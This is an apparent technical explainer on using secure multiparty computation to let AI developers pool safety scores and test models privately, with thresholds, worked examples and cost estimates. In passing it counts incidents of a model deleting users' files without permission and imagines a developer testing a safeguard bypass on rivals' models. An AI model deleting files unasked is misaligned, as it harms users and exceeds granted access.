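| Unknown | Statistical or computational | Guaranteed | 2tₛ + tₐ < n | 2 and 1 | 2 and 2, or 3 and 0 |
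| Synchronous | Computational | Abort | t < n | 5 | 6 |
| Asynchronous after one punctual broadcast | Computational | Guaranteed | t < n/2 | 2 | 3 |
| Asynchronous, with trusted counters | Computational | Guaranteed | t < n/2 | 2 | 3 |
| Asynchronous, with a blockchain and trusted key set-up | Computational | Guaranteed | t < n/2 | 2 | 3 |
| Asynchronous, with a helper (honest majority) | Computational | Fairness | t < n/2 | 2 | 3 |
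| Synchronous, with a helper | Computational | Fairness | t < n | 5 | 6 |

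## How many compromised or silent developers can a given group bear?

The number of corrupt parties is a whole number, so the limits rise in steps as a group grows. For perfect security with guaranteed output delivery, the largest possible values of t are:

| Parties (n) | Synchronous network | Asynchronous network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
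| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 | 4 | 3 |

Adding a sixth, eighth, eleventh or twelfth member does not let the group tolerate more corrupt members under either limit. It can make the group less safe, because it adds another company that might cheat and another server that an intruder might break into.

Suppose each member has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that more than one is corrupt is 2.3% in a group of five and 3.3% in a group of six. On a synchronous network, a group of seven exceeds its limit only if at least three members are corrupt, and the chance of that is 0.4%. On an asynchronous network, a group of seven can still tolerate only one corrupt member, so the risk rises to 4.4%. A group of nine can tolerate two, which lowers the risk to 0.8%.

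### When too many are corrupt

Lucas, Raub and Maurer (2009) point out in *Hybrid-Secure MPC* that most MPC protocols provide all their guarantees up to the threshold and none beyond it. In practice, some guarantees fail sooner than others.

With t = 1, secrecy fails completely if two developers collude. They only have to keep their shares and combine them privately to read all the counts and intermediate results, and the weights of any model that a developer has entered. The protocol's messages would not reveal this to the other four developers, and the two could do it years after the computation.

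A total is harder to falsify than a product. Under the earlier condition for correcting errors, six developers could still recover a total if two of their six shares were false, but they would need seven shares to recover a product.

The honest developers may also notice a wrong or missing result. Developer C's count of 20 alone adds 3.3 to the average of the six counts, so C would know that a reported average of 3 was false.

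Some protocols lose their guarantees more gradually as the number of corrupt parties grows. Lucas and colleagues' hybrid protocols, for example, give up some robustness to keep inputs computationally secret from larger coalitions. Acharya, Hazay and Venkitasubramaniam (2026), in *On Achieving "Best-in-the-Multiverse" MPC*, determine exactly when one protocol can guarantee output against some coalitions, fairness against others and security with abort against still others.

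### Counting different kinds of fault

The table assumes that every corrupt party is active, but a crashed server does less harm than a lying one. Let a be the number of actively corrupt parties, p the number of passively corrupt ones and s the number that may fall silent without leaking anything. Hirt and Mularczyk (2020), in *Efficient MPC with a Mixed Adversary*, give the condition for perfect security in a synchronous network:

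3a + 2p + s < n.

The weights follow from how the parties multiply. To hide a secret from a + p parties, they need polynomials of degree a + p. Products then lie on polynomials of degree 2(a + p), and confirming one requires 2(a + p) + 1 correct shares. Passively corrupt parties supply correct shares, so the group can count on n − a − s of them. This number must exceed 2(a + p), which gives the condition.

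*Trading Correctness for Privacy in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, 1998) introduced this way of counting. It required only that 2a + 2p + s and 3a + p + s both be less than n. *An Error in the Mixed Adversary Protocol by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer* (Damgård, 1999) showed that the protocol needed a stricter condition.

The correction matters for a group of five developers. With one active and one passive member, both of the original sums are 4, which is below 5. The corrected sum is 5, so the group cannot tolerate this combination.

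*General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, 1999) proves that no other protocol could do better. If a better protocol existed, three organisations could run it, with P and Q each acting as two of the five developers and R as the fifth. The protocol would have to keep secrets from P and from Q, and give the right answer even if R lied.

As in the proof for network-agnostic protocols, P and Q each hold a bit and want to know whether both bits are 1. Neither can safely reveal anything to the other first, so they must rely on R. A lying R might then guess the messages that produce a wrong answer, which perfect security does not allow.

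For six developers, these are the largest combinations that satisfy the corrected condition:

| Active | Passive | Silent | 3a + 2p + s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Six developers can therefore bear one liar and two silent members, while five can bear one liar and only one silent member, so a sixth member is useful if the group expects crashes. In larger groups, most members can be faulty. For example, thirteen developers can bear two liars and six silent members. A member that both leaks its data and crashes counts as both passive and silent, for a total of three, the same as a liar.

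The developers have to choose a row before they start, partly because the row determines the degree of their polynomials. Damgård, Escudero and Ravi prove in *Information-Theoretically Secure MPC against Mixed Dynamic Adversaries* that no single perfectly secure protocol, even one that may abort, can cover every allowed mix of active and passive corruption.

A single protocol can cover every allowed mix of active and silent corruption if it computes only one result. If the group also wants to store shared secrets, such as test questions for next year's models, every mix must also satisfy 3a + 1.5s ≤ n. With six developers, such a protocol could handle either one liar and two silent members or four silent members, but not five.

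### Members with unreliable connections

In this calculation, a silent party never comes back, whereas a real server may lose a few messages and recover. Zikas, Hauser and Maurer, in *Realistic Failures in Secure Multi-party Computation*, list restarts, overloaded routers and thunderstorms as causes of such losses. They show that a party counts twice if it may lose both incoming and outgoing messages, and once if it may lose only one kind. Six developers can therefore tolerate one liar and one party whose connection is unreliable in both directions, because the liar counts three times and 3 + 2 is less than 6.

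If a message does not arrive, the receiver needs to know whether its own connection is at fault. Zikas and colleagues solve this by sending a copy of the message through every developer. With one liar and one unreliable connection among six developers, the receiver should get responses from at least four, counting itself. A developer that received nothing to forward has to say so, and this counts as a response. If there are fewer than four responses, the receiver concludes that its own connection has failed, withdraws and tells the others. Otherwise it accepts a value that at least two developers report.

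These weights apply only to synchronous networks.

### Who controls the parties?

Whether a group stays within these limits depends on how many parties one adversary can control. If developers A and B run the protocol on the same cloud provider's machines, an intruder there might obtain both sets of shares. An investor with influence over both developers, or a supplier whose software they both install, could do the same. With t = 1, one such breach would expose every shared value. Shared dependencies like these also invalidate the earlier probabilities, which assumed that members become corrupt independently.

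A cautious group could treat A and B as one party, leaving five parties, which can still tolerate one corrupt party on either kind of network. If C and D also share a host, only four separate parties remain, and they can't tolerate any corrupt party on an asynchronous network. If all six run the same program, a serious flaw in it may let one attacker control them all, and no protocol can protect against that. Using independently written programs would reduce this risk.

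Merging parties is too crude when their connections overlap. Suppose A and B share a host, and B and C share an investor. Treating A, B and C as one party would guard against a conspiracy of all three, although A and C have nothing in common.

In 1997, Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer proposed a more precise approach, in which the parties replace the number t with a list of every coalition that might be corrupt. The adversary may control any one coalition on the list or part of it. Hirt and Maurer's condition for perfect security in a synchronous network is that no three coalitions on the list together include all the parties, as Brazitikos and Zikas explain in *General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation*. In an asynchronous network, no four may do so, as Appan and Chandramouli explain. If the list contains every group of t parties, these conditions become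 t < n/3 and t < n/4.

Suppose D and E also share a host, and E and F share an investor. The list for the six developers is then:

- A and B
- B and C
- D and E
- E and F

A, C, D and F each appear in only one pair, so no three pairs include everyone. The group can therefore tolerate the corruption of any one pair in a synchronous network, although the ordinary limit allows only one corrupt member. It cannot do so in an asynchronous network, because the four pairs together include everyone.

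If D, E and F had no connections, the list would contain A and B, B and C, and three single developers. It would then take all five entries to include everyone, so a perfectly secure protocol could tolerate any coalition on the list in either a synchronous or an asynchronous network. If C and D also had a connection in the original example, the pairs A and B, C and D, and E and F would include everyone. No perfectly secure protocol could then tolerate all the coalitions, even in a synchronous network.

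### Sharing a secret according to a list

The parties can adapt secret sharing to such a list by splitting each secret into one piece per coalition and giving that piece to everyone outside the coalition. Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues, in *MPC vs. SFE*, use this method. For the four pairs above, A could split its count of 12 into 40, 30, 25 and 18, which add up to 113, or 12 modulo 101:

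| Piece | Hidden from | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A and B | C, D, E and F |
| 30 | B and C | A, D, E and F |
| 25 | D and E | A, B, C and F |
| 18 | E and F | A, B, C and D |

Every pair on the list lacks one piece, so no pair learns anything about the secret from its pieces. A is the dealer and already knows its own count, but the same arrangement would keep A and B from learning another developer's secret.

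The list also helps expose lies. Suppose the developers reveal the first piece, and D and E announce 41 while C and F announce 40. If 41 were right, C and F would both be lying, but they are not a coalition on the list, so the piece must be 40.

This reasoning holds only if the list is complete. A and C hold all four pieces between them, so they could read the secret if they had a connection the others didn't know about. An ordinary protocol with t = 1 would not protect against that pair either.

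*Perfectly Secure Synchronous MPC with Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees Against General Adversaries* (Appan, Chandramouli and Choudhury, 2022) uses lists of coalitions that might be corrupt when the parties do not know whether their network delivers messages on time. In its example, eight parties can tolerate certain coalitions of three if messages arrive on time and certain pairs if they do not, in each case one member more than the ordinary limit.

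The example allows parties 7 and 8 to be corrupt only if messages arrive on time. The protocol requires that no three coalitions from the synchronous list and one from the asynchronous list together include everyone. The synchronous list contains the coalition of parties 1, 2 and 3, the coalition of parties 4, 5 and 6, and party 7 alone. Adding party 8 to the asynchronous list would break the rule, because those three coalitions and party 8 include everyone.

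Lists are practical mainly for small groups. Appan and Chandramouli cite an estimate that a list for 25 parties would contain about a million coalitions, and the traffic per multiplication in their perfectly secure protocol grows with the square of the number of coalitions. In *Compact Adversary Structures* (2016), Hirt shows that any general method must produce extremely long protocols for some lists. For lists that differ from an ordinary limit by only a few coalitions, he proposes describing just the differences.

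### Adding members that have no model to test

Fitzi and colleagues note in their 1999 paper that the parties that compute need not be the ones that supply inputs. The six developers could therefore invite universities or public bodies to hold shares and join the computation.

Adding one outside member would raise the synchronous limit from one corrupt member to two. Adding three would make a group of nine, which can tolerate two corrupt members on either kind of network. Adding seven would make a group of thirteen, which can tolerate four on a synchronous network and three on an asynchronous one. These gains require the new members to be independent. Two agencies that use the same government data centre may add only one separate party, and a university laboratory that depends on a developer's money may add none.

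Alternatively, outside organisations could do all the computing. If seven did so in a synchronous network, any two of them could collude and still be unable to read the inputs or falsify the result. Even five colluding developers would learn nothing about the sixth's input beyond what the result reveals, unless they also controlled at least three of the seven organisations. A developer that only supplies an input does not count towards t, even if it cheats, because verifiable secret sharing binds it to one value.

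This arrangement also spares developers from running servers throughout the computation, but they have to trust organisations that may have less experience in protecting valuable secrets. Adding computing parties increases traffic, so a group has little reason to choose eight, eleven or twelve unless it expects some members to crash.

### When break-ins happen one after another

Computing an average takes little time, but developers might keep shared weights or test questions for months. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues note in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* that a fixed limit on corruption can be unrealistic for very long computations. With t = 1, an intruder could copy C's shares in March, lose access, and copy D's in June. Only one developer would be corrupt at any time, but the intruder would have enough shares to read every stored secret.

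The developers can prevent this by refreshing their shares. In the example with four developers, A shared its count of 12 with the line 12 + 3x. To refresh the shares, each developer secret-shares the number 0 with a random line, say 9x, 14x, 11x and 6x. These lines add up to 40x. Everyone adds the new shares to the old one and deletes the old one:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares, 12 + 3x | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
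| New shares, 12 + 43x | 55 | 98 | 40 | 83 |

The secret is still 12, but combining an old share with a new one no longer recovers it. An intruder with C's old share of 21 and D's new share of 83 would calculate a count of 37. Because the change in slope is random and unknown to the intruder, the two shares are compatible with every possible count. If corruption is active, the developers also need to check that each of them shared a 0, since any other number would change the secret.

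With refreshing, t limits the number of corrupt parties in each period between refreshes rather than over the whole life of the secret. The developers have to remove the intruder from each server and delete the old shares, including any backups. Refreshing does not protect against two developers that choose to collude, because they can combine their current shares at any time.

Earlier perfectly secure protocols of this kind generally required every party to stay online. A newer approach divides the work into layers, and the parties in each layer can go offline once they have passed on their data. *PUFF* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the traffic per operation in this approach from order n⁹ to order n⁶, while still guaranteeing a result. For six parties, this is a 216-fold reduction, ignoring constants. A computation with 100 sequential multiplications needs 113 layers instead of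 1,008.

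## What can developers learn by pooling scores that each measured at home?

In the least demanding kind of joint evaluation, each developer keeps its model in-house. The developers agree on a test, each runs it on its own model, and they enter only the scores into the protocol, as the six developers did with their counts of harmful responses. They can pool incident counts the same way. For example, each developer could enter the number of times in the past quarter that its model deleted a user's files without permission.

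In return for the low cost, the developers have to trust one another to run the test properly and enter the true scores.

### The price of each metric

The six counts are 12, 7, 20, 5, 9 and 13. Suppose the developers enter each count as ten bits and use the bit-by-bit comparison described earlier. The costs are then as follows:

| Metric | Result | Multiplications | Rounds of multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
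| Mean | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 23.7 | 6 | 1 |
| Number of developers above 15 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Highest count | 20 | 145 | 33 |
| Full ranking, worst first | C, F, A, E, B, D | 285 | 10 |

The variance measures how widely the counts are spread. It equals the mean of the squared counts minus the square of the mean, so the parties have to multiply each count by itself. The squares add up to 868, and 868/6 − 11² is 23.7. If all six models had the same true rate of 11 harmful responses per 1,000 prompts, chance alone would produce a variance of about 9 on average. The higher variance suggests that some models are safer than others, without revealing which.

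The other metrics need comparisons. Comparing a secret count with a public level takes relatively little communication, because multiplying a secret bit by a public one requires no messages. A count is above 15 exactly when at least one of its six highest bits is 1. Combining six bits with "or" takes five multiplications, so six developers' counts take 30.

Comparing two secret counts takes 19 multiplications. To find the highest count, the parties must also carry the larger one forward without learning which it is, which takes another ten multiplications, one for each bit. Five such steps take 145 multiplications. If the parties arrange these steps like a knockout tournament, they need three stages of eleven rounds each.

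A full ranking takes 15 comparisons, one for each pair of developers. No comparison depends on another's result, so the parties can do them all at once. Ranking needs about twice as many multiplications as finding the maximum but fewer than a third of the rounds, so it could be faster on a slow connection. The parties can also send each developer only the shares of its own rank. C would then learn that its model did worst, and the others would learn only their own ranks.

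If corrupt developers might enter something other than bits, checking all 60 bits takes 60 more multiplications. Even with that check, these computations are tiny compared with the million multiplications that 100 parties completed in about 20 seconds in the *Asterisk* experiment. *Privacy-Preserving Collaboration Using Cryptography* describes a software framework from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that supplies comparing and sorting as ready-made "gadgets", so programmers don't have to build every comparison themselves.

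### Replacing comparisons with flags

If the danger level is public, the developers can avoid secret comparisons. Each one checks at home whether its count is above 15 and enters a flag of 1 for yes or 0 for no. The sum of the flags is the number of developers above the level. To reveal only whether any developer is above it, the parties can combine the six flags with "or", which takes five multiplications.

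Flags can also give a rough maximum. Suppose the developers agree on five bands, and each enters a 1 for the band that contains its count and a 0 for the others. The totals are:

| Harmful responses per 1,000 prompts | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10–14 | 15–19 | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone can now see that the highest count is at least 20, and the parties only had to add numbers. To catch invalid entries, they would check that each flag is 0 or 1, which takes 30 multiplications, and that each developer's flags add up to 1, which takes none. But the bands reveal more than the maximum alone would, and totals from a small group can expose individual members.

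### Wages in Boston

The Boston wage study mentioned at the beginning used only addition. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked. Each employer added a random mask to its payroll figure and sent the masked figure to a server at Boston University, along with the mask itself, encrypted so that only the Boston Women's Workforce Council could decrypt it. The university added up the masked figures, and the council added up the masks. Subtracting the council's total from the university's gave the true payroll total.

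With the six developers' counts and arithmetic modulo 101, this could look as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 12 | 7 | 20 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 66 |
| Mask, seen by the council | 30 | 88 | 45 | 61 | 17 | 70 | 8 |
| Masked count, seen by the university | 42 | 95 | 65 | 66 | 26 | 83 | 74 |

The council subtracts 8 from 74 and gets 66.

Lapets and colleagues assume that at most one party is passively corrupt and that no parties collude. If the university and the council had colluded, they could have read every employer's figures. Either could also have withheld or falsified the result. If the council in the example subtracted 26 instead of 8, it would report an average of 8 instead of 11, and nobody would notice. The software encrypted the masks with 1,024-bit RSA keys, so secrecy was only computational.

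The study therefore fell far short of the error-free guarantees behind the n/3 and n/4 limits. Lapets and colleagues considered passive security sufficient because both organisations wanted the study to succeed and would have faced legal risks if they had obtained private data.

About 40 employers took part in 2015, about 70 in 2016 and 114 in 2017, when they employed roughly 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. For every dollar that white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49, according to *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues. The gender gap was larger than official estimates. The council has continued to measure the gap, and Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports a later result.

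Mistakes are awkward to handle when nobody can see the entries. In March 2018, the same team worked with nine companies that pooled figures on their spending with minority-owned businesses, and one company's figure exceeded the software's maximum of about 4.3 billion. The team enlarged the range without opening anyone's data, but learned that this company's figure was above the old maximum. Developers can reduce this risk by agreeing on units and ranges beforehand. For instance, *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) converts its inputs to billions of dollars and assumes that each lies between 0 and 10,000.

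Some Boston employers still insisted on a non-disclosure agreement, although neither recipient could interpret the submitted data alone. Lapets and colleagues suggest that a "non-collusion agreement" with penalties would have protected the employers better.

### Losses from cyberattacks

The closest precedent for pooling AI incidents is SCRAM, a platform for measuring cyber risk (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, *SCRAM*, 2020). Companies keep quiet about cyberattacks because they fear bad publicity and don't want competitors to learn about their security (MIT News, *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*). AI developers have similar reasons to keep quiet about safety failures.

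SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers while they stay encrypted. Each firm encrypts its data and sends it to a central server. The server adds up the data from all the firms and returns an encrypted result, which the firms can decrypt only if all of them use their keys.

*Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, reports that the first computation, in 2020, pooled data from six firms, although MIT News says seven. Three kinds of security failure had each caused losses totalling more than $1 million. One was communication over unauthorised ports, network entry points that a firm should keep closed. Every firm said it had blocked these ports, so the pooled losses exposed a weakness that a survey of defences would have missed.

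Reynolds and colleagues later used SCRAM with 25 US firms. The firms rated how fully they had implemented 22 security controls and entered the number and cost of incidents between January 2021 and June 2023. For each incident, a firm could name up to five controls that had failed. The platform computed sums and used flags to count how many losses fell into each of five bands. AI developers could use the same format to learn which safeguards fail most often and how much harm follows.

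A firm can then privately compare its own figures with the averages. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) gives an example for municipalities. A municipality with average security has a 1.6% chance of an incident each year, with an average loss of $157,688 per incident, so it should expect to lose $2,523 a year. One with 30% lower security should expect to lose nearly five times as much.

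Decrypting SCRAM's results requires every firm's key, so five colluding firms could not decrypt the sixth's entries, though they could subtract their own figures from the totals to find its contribution. Any firm can also block the result by withholding its key, so SCRAM does not provide guaranteed output delivery. Its secrecy is computational. Neither MIT News nor Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* mentions a way to detect a server that adds incorrectly, so it is safest to assume that SCRAM protects only against passive corruption.

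Two practical difficulties would probably recur among AI developers. Help Net Security quotes the project's researchers as saying that many firms wanted to see the first results before contributing data. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) reports that one participant submitted wrongly formatted data. The paper's own system takes its data from a platform that records incidents in a standard format. AI developers would first have to agree on what counts as a harmful response or a safety incident.

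### Farm finances in Denmark

The Danish project computed more than sums. Banks wanted to find the most efficient farms among customers with too much debt, and a consultancy had confidential data on many farms. *Confidential Benchmarking based on Multiparty Computation* (Damgård, Damgård and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype that scored a bank's customer against the consultancy's data and revealed only the score to the bank. An AI developer could similarly learn how its model compares with the rest of the industry without seeing any other developer's results.

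The system computed the score by linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under constraints. Two servers ran the computation on data from about 2,500 users, and answers took about 25 seconds.

The two servers used a modified version of SPDZ, which tolerates active corruption of all but one party, so a single cheating server could not read the data or falsify the score. This protection is stronger than that in Boston, but a corrupt server could still stop the computation, and secrecy was only computational.

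### Could AI developers have stronger guarantees?

All three projects relied on computational security and let a single party block the result. For sums, stronger guarantees would have required little communication. With t = 1, six developers can verifiably share their counts and reveal the total by sending one another fewer than 400 numbers, not counting the broadcasts that settle disputes.

The Boston team had other reasons. It wanted to let any number of employers join with only a web browser and stay online only while they entered their data. It also did not want to link entries to the employers that submitted them. Lapets and colleagues explain that protecting against active corruption would have required a way to tell valid entries from invalid ones, such as a list of participants drawn up in advance.

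Six AI developers would know who was taking part and could easily run their own servers. So they could compute every metric in the first table with perfect security and a guaranteed result if at most one of them was corrupt. This holds for both kinds of network, but the result may leave out one developer's scores if messages can be delayed without bound.

### Which safety questions suit this design?

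Pooling works best for questions about the whole industry, when every developer is allowed to see the test. Developers could find out how common a type of failure is, whether it is becoming more frequent, which safeguards fail most often, or whether any model has crossed an agreed danger level. A government could use the last answer to decide whether to investigate, without demanding every company's results.

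The design does not work for evaluations that depend on a secret test. A developer has to see an evaluator's prompts to run them on its own model, and it could then train the model to pass. The evaluator could withhold the prompts until every developer had fixed the version it would test, but the prompts would no longer be secret for the next round.

The same problem arises if developer B finds a way around its own model's safeguards and wants to know whether it works on other developers' models. Those developers cannot test the attack without learning it. B could keep it secret only if their models ran inside the protocol, on a prompt that the developers could not read.

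## What would it cost to run a language model inside the protocol?

To test its attack on A's model inside the protocol, developer B would secret-share its prompts, and A would secret-share the model's weights. The parties would jointly compute the model's answers and a score, and reveal only the score.

Today's language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time.

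### From a secret question to a score

A joint test could run as follows:

1. B splits its question into tokens, using A's published vocabulary. For each token, B shares a list with one entry per vocabulary item, containing a 1 for the token and 0s elsewhere.
2. The parties multiply each list by a table from A's model, which turns the token into a row of several thousand numbers.
3. Each layer first normalises these numbers, bringing them to a standard scale. Its attention step then mixes in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward step passes the result through large matrices of weights.
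4. A final matrix gives every vocabulary item a score. The parties find the highest score by secret comparisons, which gives them shares of a new list with a single 1. They feed this list back in to produce the next token.
5. For a multiple-choice question, the parties need only compare the scores of the answer letters. They multiply the resulting list by B's shared list of correct answers and get a shared 1 or 0. They add these up over all questions and reveal the total.

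All parties have to know which operations to perform, so the model's architecture and the length of the text stay visible in most systems of this kind (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*). A would protect its weights but not its architecture.

### Rounding numbers that nobody can see

The protocols calculate with whole numbers, but a model's weights are fractions. The usual solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a multiple of a small unit. With a unit of 0.01, the parties store 1.25 as 125 and 0.40 as 40. Multiplying these gives 5,000, but the correct product, 0.50, should be stored as 50. The parties must divide by 100 after every multiplication, or the numbers soon become too large.

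The parties cannot round a product by rounding their own shares of it, because the shares look random. They instead prepare shares of a random mask, say 8,317,777, and of the mask rounded down, 83,177. They reveal the product plus the mask, 8,322,777, round it down to 83,227 and subtract the shared 83,177, which leaves shares of the rounded product, 50. The result is sometimes off by one in the last place. The mask also has to be much larger than the product, and even then the revealed sum leaks a negligible amount of information, so the security is statistical rather than perfect.

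Rounding is easier if the parties calculate modulo a power of two, because they can then drop binary digits. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that rounding takes a resource-intensive division when the modulus is a prime, as in Shamir's method. Rounding is also easy to get wrong, and *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference* (2023) reports a hidden security flaw in many of the faster methods.

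### The steps that are hard to compute on shares

On an ordinary computer, a transformer spends most of its time multiplying matrices, but under MPC the slowest steps are usually computing three kinds of function that additions and multiplications can only approximate.

**Softmax** turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, it subtracts the highest score from each, giving 0, −1 and −2. It then raises the constant e to these powers, giving about 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Dividing each of these by their sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The parties need secret comparisons to find the highest score, then must compute exponentials and a division.

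**Activation functions** are applied between the matrix multiplications of the feed-forward step. A common one, GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly 0, with a smooth curve in between.

**Normalisation** divides by the square root of the variance.

*Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) computes these functions with lookup tables. The parties read an entry of a public table without any of them learning which entry it is. They first prepare shares of a list of 0s with a single 1 at a random position. They then reveal the distance between that position and the position of the entry they want, rotate the list by this distance, and multiply it by the table.

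A table of every possible 32-bit number would have over four billion entries, so Cheng and colleagues shrink the range first. A decimal version would find 1/347 by first comparing 347 with 10, 100 and 1,000. It is larger than two of them, so it has three digits. The parties then scale it to 0.347, look up 1/0.347 ≈ 2.88 and scale back to get 0.00288. The actual protocol uses powers of 256 and a table of fewer than 4,096 entries.

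Polynomials can replace tables, but they are accurate only within a chosen interval. Wang and colleagues explain that the result can diverge sharply outside it, so they retrain their models to keep the numbers inside. Retraining would defeat the purpose of a safety test, which should measure the model that the developer offers.

Even without retraining the model, running it inside the protocol introduces small errors. Cheng and colleagues ran BERT, an older model that classifies text, on a question-answering benchmark. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 90.2%, or to 89.1% with a faster setting that uses fewer digits. The larger drop would be 15 answers in 1,000, which exceeds the number of harmful responses counted for five of the six developers. Developers would need to check that the protocol's errors are small compared with the differences they want to measure.

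### An estimate for seven billion parameters

A model the size of Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each layer represents a token as 4,096 numbers, expands them to 11,008 in its feed-forward step, and has 32 attention heads that each weight the earlier tokens separately. Suppose six developers run it with protection against passive corruption only, have already processed 512 tokens, and can each send one gigabit per second.

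Generating a token uses almost every weight once and, including the attention step, takes about 6.7 billion multiplications. If each developer sent an eight-byte number to each of the other five for every multiplication, the six would send a total of 1.6 terabytes per token, which would take 36 minutes.

Most of these multiplications belong to dot products, in which the parties multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results. Each party can multiply and add its own shares, then reshare only the sum. A dot product of 4,096 pairs therefore needs no more communication than a single multiplication. The model has about two million dot products per token, plus about a million separate multiplications, so the traffic falls to 0.7 gigabytes, though rounding might double this.

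The other functions now account for most of the data sent. For each token, the parties compute about 520,000 exponentials, 520,000 comparisons and 350,000 activations. If each takes 200 multiplications of single bits, with one byte per share, these functions add about 8 gigabytes. The total is then roughly 10 gigabytes, which takes 13 seconds to send.

The parties also have to wait for one another. In Cheng and colleagues' protocol, a comparison takes 18 rounds, and a division or square root takes 42. Finding the highest of 512 attention scores takes nine successive comparisons, and each layer also needs one division and two square roots. That is nearly 300 rounds per layer, or about 10,000 per token with the remaining steps included. At half a millisecond per round, the wait for each token is 5 seconds. Between continents, at 35 milliseconds per round, it is nearly six minutes.

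The longer wait may be more realistic. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) argue in *Beyond Latency* that it is hard to guarantee that parties do not collude if all their servers are in one place under a single provider.

Perfect security with a guaranteed result takes more resources, and how much more depends partly on which corruption limit applies. *Scalable Secure Multiparty Computation with Perfect Security from Preprocessing* (Song and Ye, 2025) proves that when a group tolerates as many corrupt parties as the n/3 limit allows, either the communication or the data prepared beforehand for a dot product must grow with its length. Four developers with one corrupt member would therefore lose the reduction from 6.7 billion multiplications to a few million.

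Six developers with one corrupt member would keep it, because a group with fewer than n/4 corrupt members can correct false products directly. Verifiable sharing takes about ten times as many numbers as ordinary sharing in a group of this size, which raises the estimate to about 100 gigabytes per token. Sending that much data takes over two minutes, and the extra rounds add more delay.

### What researchers have measured

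No measured system for large transformers comes close to these guarantees. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026. Of these, 55 protect only against passive corruption and four protect against active corruption; the assumption is unclear for the other three. The systems' assumptions differ so much that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs can be compared directly.

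*Puma* (2023) was the first to run a model with seven billion parameters, at about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Most later tests used much smaller models. The table shows Puma alongside newer results, with figures for Puma, SIGMA and BumbleBee from Das and colleagues and those for BERT-large from *FuseFSS* (2026). A "dealer" is a trusted party that prepares keys in advance.

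| System | Model (parameters) | Parties | Corruption | Network | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puma, 2023 | LLaMA (7 billion) | 3 | Passive | Local, 20 Gbit/s | 164 s per further token | 2.1 GB |
| SIGMA, 2024 | Llama 2 (7–13 billion) | 2 and a dealer | Passive | Local, GPUs | 23–38 s per pass | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| BumbleBee, 2025 | LLaMA (7 billion) | 2 | Passive | Local | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB |
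| FuseFSS, 2026 | BERT-large (340 million) | 2, with prepared keys | Passive | Local, GPUs | 3.0 s per text | 2.4 GB, plus 37 GB of keys |
| Mosformer, 2025 | GPT-2 (124 million) | 3 | Active, with abort | Local, 1 Gbit/s | 39 s per pass, plus 274 s of preparation | 3.1 GB, plus 33.7 GB |
| Mosformer, 2025 | GPT-2 (124 million) | 3 | Active, with abort | 400 Mbit/s, 4 ms delay | 99 s per pass, plus 673 s of preparation | 3.1 GB, plus 33.7 GB |

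SIGMA and FuseFSS get their speed partly from graphics processors (GPUs) and partly from function secret sharing, a computational technique that compresses prepared lists, like those used for table lookups, into keys. The keys are still very large, and Huang and colleagues note that each can be used only once. Sending SIGMA's 255 gigabytes of keys over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than three and a half minutes, compared with 23 seconds for the inference itself.

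*Comet* (2025) measured two models of about seven billion parameters on a five-gigabit connection. With a 512-token prompt, they took more than an hour to generate 16 tokens. Communication took over 90% of that time, so faster processors would help little. Cloud providers also charge for traffic by the gigabyte. At an assumed price of five cents per gigabyte, Puma's traffic for a 1,000-token answer would cost about $105.

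In Mosformer, the checks that protect against lies increase GPT-2's running time on the local network from 9.7 to 39 seconds and the data sent from 0.45 to 3.1 gigabytes, excluding preparation.

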